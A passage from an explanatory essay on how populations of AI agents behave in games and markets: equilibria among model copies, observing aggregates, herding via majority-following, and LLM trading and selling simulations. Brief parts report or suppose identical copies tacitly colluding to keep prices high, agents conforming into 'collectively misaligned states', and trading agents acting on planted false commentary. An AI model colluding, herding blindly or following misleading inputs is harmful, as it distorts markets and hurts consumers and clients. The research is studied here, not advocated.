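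Defenders of the first argument point out that copies accepting this reply will all end up with 0.0001. Causal decision theorists can agree, and add that a designer therefore has good reason to build copies that cooperate. But they think this gives a single copy no reason to sell less once the others' policies are in place. The two sides disagree about whether a copy chooses only one seller's action or the result of reasoning that all 100 copies carry out.

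Yang's theorems hold the other agents' policies fixed, as causal decision theory does. A vendor doesn't have to decide whether causal decision theory is right, because the vendor's choice of policy causes all the copies to change.

In some games, the two views recommend the same policy. On the two identical roads, the best shared probability is one half, which is also the equilibrium. With nine jobs and two servers, the best shared probability is only slightly better than the equilibrium. In the Cournot market, profits differ 25-fold, but only if all the sellers are copies. If only 50 were copies, and the other sellers anticipated that these 50 would choose as one, the copies would earn 0.0004, the same as under a single operator. This is less than a tenth of what they would earn by treating their choices as separate.

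## When agents can see the aggregate

On many platforms, an AI agent can read published prices, queue lengths or traffic reports before it acts. The equilibrium policy of the nonatomic game uses none of this information, but Yang writes that his result is "independent of the observatory power of players", so an agent should lose little by following the policy even if it can see everything.

In Yang's discrete paper, an agent may learn something each period about the others' states before it acts, and about their states and actions afterwards. What it learns can range from nothing to the full distribution, and it may remember all of it. Yang argues that these details don't matter.

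But his theorems cover only deviations that also ignore the other agents' states, so they don't apply to an agent that checks a queue and waits when it is long.

Suppose one agent responds to the aggregate it sees, while all the others follow the equilibrium policy and ignore what they see. The aggregate probably stays close to the forecast, and the observer can barely move it. Because payoffs and transitions change smoothly with the aggregate, the true value of each action differs from its forecast value by at most a small amount *η*. The action with the highest forecast value is therefore at most 2*η* worse than the truly best one, since the forecast value can be *η* too high for the first and *η* too low for the second. Repeating this argument backward from the last period shows that the observer's total gain also goes to zero as the population grows.

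So Yang's claim is correct under his premises, including independent shocks. It also requires that the other agents don't react to what they see. The claim concerns averages, so seeing the aggregate can still help an agent in rare situations. After the outage in the earlier queue example, an agent that saw how many others were waiting could have avoided sending a request that would probably have failed.

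### The value of looking

In the two-road game, suppose one driver can see which road each of the others has chosen before choosing its own. Yang does not allow this, because his agents see the others' actions only after choosing their own. The driver takes the emptier road. Compared with flipping a coin, this saves an average time equal to 80 minutes multiplied by the average gap between the others' share on Route A and one half.

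| What the other drivers do | Saving with 50 drivers | Saving with 5,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Flip independent coins | 4.5 minutes | 0.45 minutes |
| Lean 66 to 34 toward a road that a hidden signal picks | 12.4 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| All take the road that a hidden signal picks | 39.2 minutes | 40.0 minutes |

Looking saves about 32/√*n* minutes when the coins are independent, so it is hardly worthwhile in a large population. With a hidden common signal, the saving doesn't shrink as the population grows. In the second row, the choices of any two drivers have a correlation of 0.1. Even if such a signal produced a correlation of only 0.001, looking would save about 1.3 minutes in an arbitrarily large population.

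These savings apply when only one driver sees the count. If all the drivers looked at it before choosing, it would no longer show where they were going.

### Policies that depend on common shocks

A common shock makes the aggregate unpredictable, so a good policy has to respond to the aggregate. Take the one-period queue in which half the agents have a job waiting and a request costs two thirds of a job's value. Suppose the service's capacity is now 30 percent of the population half the time and 10 percent the other half.

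If no agent can see the capacity, requesting with probability 0.6 is still an equilibrium in a large population. All requests succeed when capacity is high and a third succeed when it is low, so a request succeeds two thirds of the time. But if just one agent could see the capacity, it would send requests only when capacity was high. With a job waiting, it would gain a sixth of the job's value on average, whether there were 100 agents or a million.

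If a status page shows everyone the capacity, the equilibrium policy is to request with probability 0.9 when capacity is high and 0.3 when it is low. Two thirds of requests succeed in either case, and no agent can gain by deviating. The policy now depends on capacity as well as the agent's own state, but still not on the other agents' states.

In a longer game, past shocks also affect how many agents are still waiting. The forecast then becomes a tree with a branch for each possible history of shocks, instead of a single path. Two capacity levels over ten periods give 1,024 histories. Bergin and Bernhardt's existence proof covers games with this kind of uncertainty, which mathematicians who study mean-field games call common noise.

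An agent that can see the current aggregate may not need to remember the history, but a full distribution is a lot of information to act on. Bar Ifrach and Gabriel Weintraub suggested in 2017 that firms could track each dominant firm individually and only a few summary statistics for the small ones, such as their average size. If a firm has ten possible stock levels and the average market price is rounded to 20 values, a policy that uses both would need 200 entries per period, instead of the billions needed to track how many rivals are at each stock level.

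The same average price could occur whether most firms have nearly sold out or have full warehouses, so the firm forecasts next week's price less accurately from the average than it would from the full distribution.

### When others can see a deviation

If other agents can see what one agent does and respond to it, a small agent may no longer be negligible. *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) gives an example with a public good. Agents leave at random, and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer chooses on arrival whether to contribute and keeps to that choice until it leaves. Everyone benefits in proportion to the share of agents that contribute, and contributing has a cost. If nobody reacted to a single agent's choice, free riding would always be better.

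If newcomers can see everyone's choice and contribute only when all the agents present are contributing, one free rider stops all later contributions, and the share of contributors falls as the existing ones leave. Suppose agents leave at a rate of 1, discount the future at a rate of 0.5 and lose 0.3 by contributing. A contributor then gets 0.7 on average, while a free rider gets about 0.6, however large the population. Everyone therefore contributes in equilibrium. The nonatomic game has no such equilibrium, because no single agent's choice can affect anyone else.

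Noise removes this equilibrium. Iijima and Oyama assume that newcomers see an imperfect signal, whose distribution changes only slightly when the share of contributors changes slightly. One agent among *n* changes that share by 1/*n*, so it has almost no effect on what newcomers see. They prove that in a large population, each agent's equilibrium choice is then nearly the best choice for an agent that believes it has no influence, so nobody contributes in the example.

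They cite similar results for repeated games, including work by Edward Green in 1980 and Hamid Sabourian in 1990. If players observe one another imperfectly, the only equilibria left in large populations are those where players repeat an equilibrium of the one-period game.

A platform that publishes an exact count of the agents following some rule therefore makes it possible to punish a single violation. Adding a little random noise to the count prevents this. Rounding the count would not be enough, because one agent could still push it across a rounding boundary.

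A small seller can't punish a rival by itself, but thousands of copies of one model might all react the same way to the same public record without exchanging messages. This could protect a shared resource from overuse, and it could also keep prices high.

Noise can also determine which equilibrium agents reach. Suppose newcomers choose between a safe option that always pays 0.6 and a second option that pays the share of agents using it. If newcomers see this share exactly and are patient, the game has many equilibria, each with a different threshold for joining the second option. With a little noise and a large population, Iijima and Oyama find only one equilibrium, in which every newcomer picks the option that would be best if all shares were equally likely. The second option would pay 0.5 on average in that case, so everyone takes the safe one, although each would get 1 if they all took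 the second.

### Acting on old reports

Published information is usually somewhat out of date. Suppose 60 percent of drivers are on Route A. Each day, a share of drivers equal to *k* times the imbalance in the latest report switches to the less crowded road. If *k* is 1 and the report describes the previous day, drivers correct the imbalance in one day.

If the report is one day older, the same reaction never settles. The share on Route A goes 60, 60, 50, 40, 40, 50, 60 percent and so on, because drivers keep correcting an imbalance that has already changed. The swings die out only if *k* is below 1. That limit falls to 0.62 if the report is two days older and to 0.28 if it is five days older. These limits don't depend on the number of drivers.

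With a report from the previous day, *k* can be anything below 2. In the two-road experiment, nearly all the GPT-5.4 mini agents that knew only their own history changed roads every morning, which corresponds to a *k* of about 2.

A copy's best reaction therefore depends on the age of the report and on how strongly the other copies react to it.

### How a report describes the aggregate

When a policy responds to the aggregate, the theory also requires that response to be smooth, because otherwise a tiny error in the forecast could change what everyone does. A language model's response also depends on how the text describes the aggregate. In an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, the format of a report determined whether 17 agents on a circle gathered at one point.

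The agents started from the same positions whichever format they read. When the researchers stopped the agents' choices from affecting their movement, the paths were the same for every format, so the differences between formats came from how the agents responded to what they read.

Different formats also lead populations into different situations, which could account for some of the differences in behavior. To control for this, the researchers froze 48 situations from the GPT runs and showed each one to the model repeatedly in three formats. Changing the format shifted an average of 34 percent of the probability from one action to another, compared with 9 percent when the measurement was repeated with the same format.

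Two of the formats were histograms with identical numbers, one labelling each bar by its center and the other by the interval it covered. Switching between these labels shifted 29 percent of the probability. Adding irrelevant text to a numerical summary, without changing the numbers, shifted 41 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also responded differently to different descriptions of the same situation.

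GPT's response could also change sharply with the numbers. When the other agents formed two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, an agent that read the numerical summary mostly stayed where it was. The smallest imbalance the researchers tested was enough to make it move. A fleet that reacted this strongly to a published number would be hard to forecast when the groups were nearly equal, though this result doesn't prove that the response jumps.

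### Agents that follow the majority

Some agents follow the majority even when they have nothing to gain. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) describes experiments in which groups of agents chose between two options. Neither option was correct, and the agents had no instruction to cooperate and no reward for agreeing, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*. Agents running some of the most capable models could still settle on the same option.

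The researchers describe an agent's behavior with a simple formula, which *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) restates and measures again. If *m* is the difference between the two options' shares, an agent picks the more popular option with probability

½[1 + tanh(*βm*)].

The number *β* measures how strongly the majority attracts the agent. If all the agents keep revising their choices this way, a small difference *m* becomes about *βm* after each has chosen once, so it shrinks if *β* is below 1 and grows if *β* is above 1. With *β* = 1.5, a 55–45 split grows until about 93 percent of agents have chosen the same option.

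Even a *β* below 1 makes a population less predictable. If agents revise their choices one at a time, their average varies about as much as that of *n*(1 − *β*) independent agents. With *β* = 0.9, the average of a thousand agents varies about as much as that of a hundred independent ones. This happens even if the agents draw their random numbers independently, because each one's choice affects what the next one sees.

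In an earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo and colleagues found that *β* falls as groups grow, so groups above a critical size no longer reach agreement. This critical size grows exponentially with a model's language ability. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to perception. Agents that read a list of everyone's opinions recognized a 75–25 majority at every group size tested, but had more trouble recognizing a small majority in a long list. A platform that published a percentage instead of a list might therefore remove the limit.

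Following the majority is useful when agents need a common standard, but it is the worst response when they are choosing between two identical roads. It can also spread mistakes. ScienceAlert quotes De Marzo as saying that individually aligned agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". A follow-up study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), examines this effect.

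Agents with their own information may conform less. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. None of the studies it reviews applied the standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets.

### Trading on a shared price

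Traders' reactions to a price can make the market more stable. If an asset is worth 120 dollars and trades at 100, an informed trader buys, which raises the price and leaves the next trader with less reason to buy. Ross, So and colleagues tested this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), using a simulated market with one asset whose true value went from 100 to 120 and then to 90 over 100 rounds. Language-model agents saw the price and a noisy estimate of the true value, and traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random.

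In each run, all the language-model agents used the same model. The larger their share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When they were the only traders, the remaining pricing error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that traded more aggressively on mispricing had smaller errors.

The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. Now the error grew with the agents' share of the market. When they were the only traders, it was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Every trade had moved the price in the right direction with neutral commentary, but only 42 percent of Sonnet's trades, 54 percent of Haiku's and 68 percent of Gemini's did so with the false commentary.

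The commentary told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they would follow bad advice. But it also shows that the price can't correct an error all the traders share. Agents who wrongly believed the asset was overpriced sold it even when it was already too cheap.

Ross and colleagues also tested whether more capable models act more alike. Seven models each made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between value and price, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. Averaging over any number of such models could not reduce the variance of the remainder below about half that of a single model.

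This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors. However, the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be. The market simulations never mixed models, so they don't test whether correlation between different companies' models makes a market riskier.

### Automated selling

Reacting to the market can also worsen a fall in prices. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, used US stock returns from 1990 to 2022 to simulate AI wealth managers that invest clients' money in 20 stocks. The managers are formulas, with some settings based on studies of language models. They assess individual stocks, adjust each client's portfolio and run an automatic risk check every day.

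For half the clients, the check reduces their holdings when estimated volatility is too high, and for 30 percent, it halves their holdings when they have lost more than 15 percent. Selling lowers prices and raises volatility, which can trigger more selling. If every 1 percent fall in prices causes sales that lower them by another *κ* percent, the total fall is 1/(1 − *κ*) times the initial one, which is 2 times when *κ* is 0.5 and 5 times when it is 0.8. In the main simulation, each additional sale lowers the price by less, which keeps such cascades from growing without limit.

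The volatility estimate also relies partly on old data. Only about half its weight is on the last eleven trading days, and it includes price changes that the agents caused themselves.

Kohli found that in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods, the agents pushed the stock index down by at least 0.62 percent when they managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. It made little difference whether all the clients' agents ran on one model or had independent opinions. Agents acting on their opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, while the risk checks made them sell across all stocks at once.

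The timing of reviews mattered more. Kohli compared these agents with traditional automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days for different clients. The AI agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, although the estimates were imprecise.

The rule about 15 percent losses depends only on the client's own state. Like the margin calls discussed earlier, it can still make many agents sell at once, because their clients' losses come from the same market.

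Model concentration did matter when one company's model made an error. When a model serving 80 percent of clients became too pessimistic for five days, the index fell by up to 1.05 percent. The same error in one of ten equally popular models lowered it by 0.19 percent. When all the models received the same false information, the index fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 percent, however many companies there were. The finding that concentration has little effect on market-wide selling therefore depends on agents mostly disagreeing about *which* stocks to buy. A shared belief that all stocks will fall has much the same effect as the risk checks.

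Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents managing 10 percent of the market. They made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the 2008 replay, where prices fell more slowly, the agents sold early and bought again before the market bottomed, which made the total fall 1.5 points smaller.

Spreading clients across more companies' models left the worst falls almost unchanged, and adding random noise to the agents' opinions backfired. Changing the automation worked much better. Kohli gave clients different risk limits, spread their sales over several days and added a circuit breaker for the agents' trading. Together, these changes reduced the worst falls by 63 percent, at no measurable cost to the clients.
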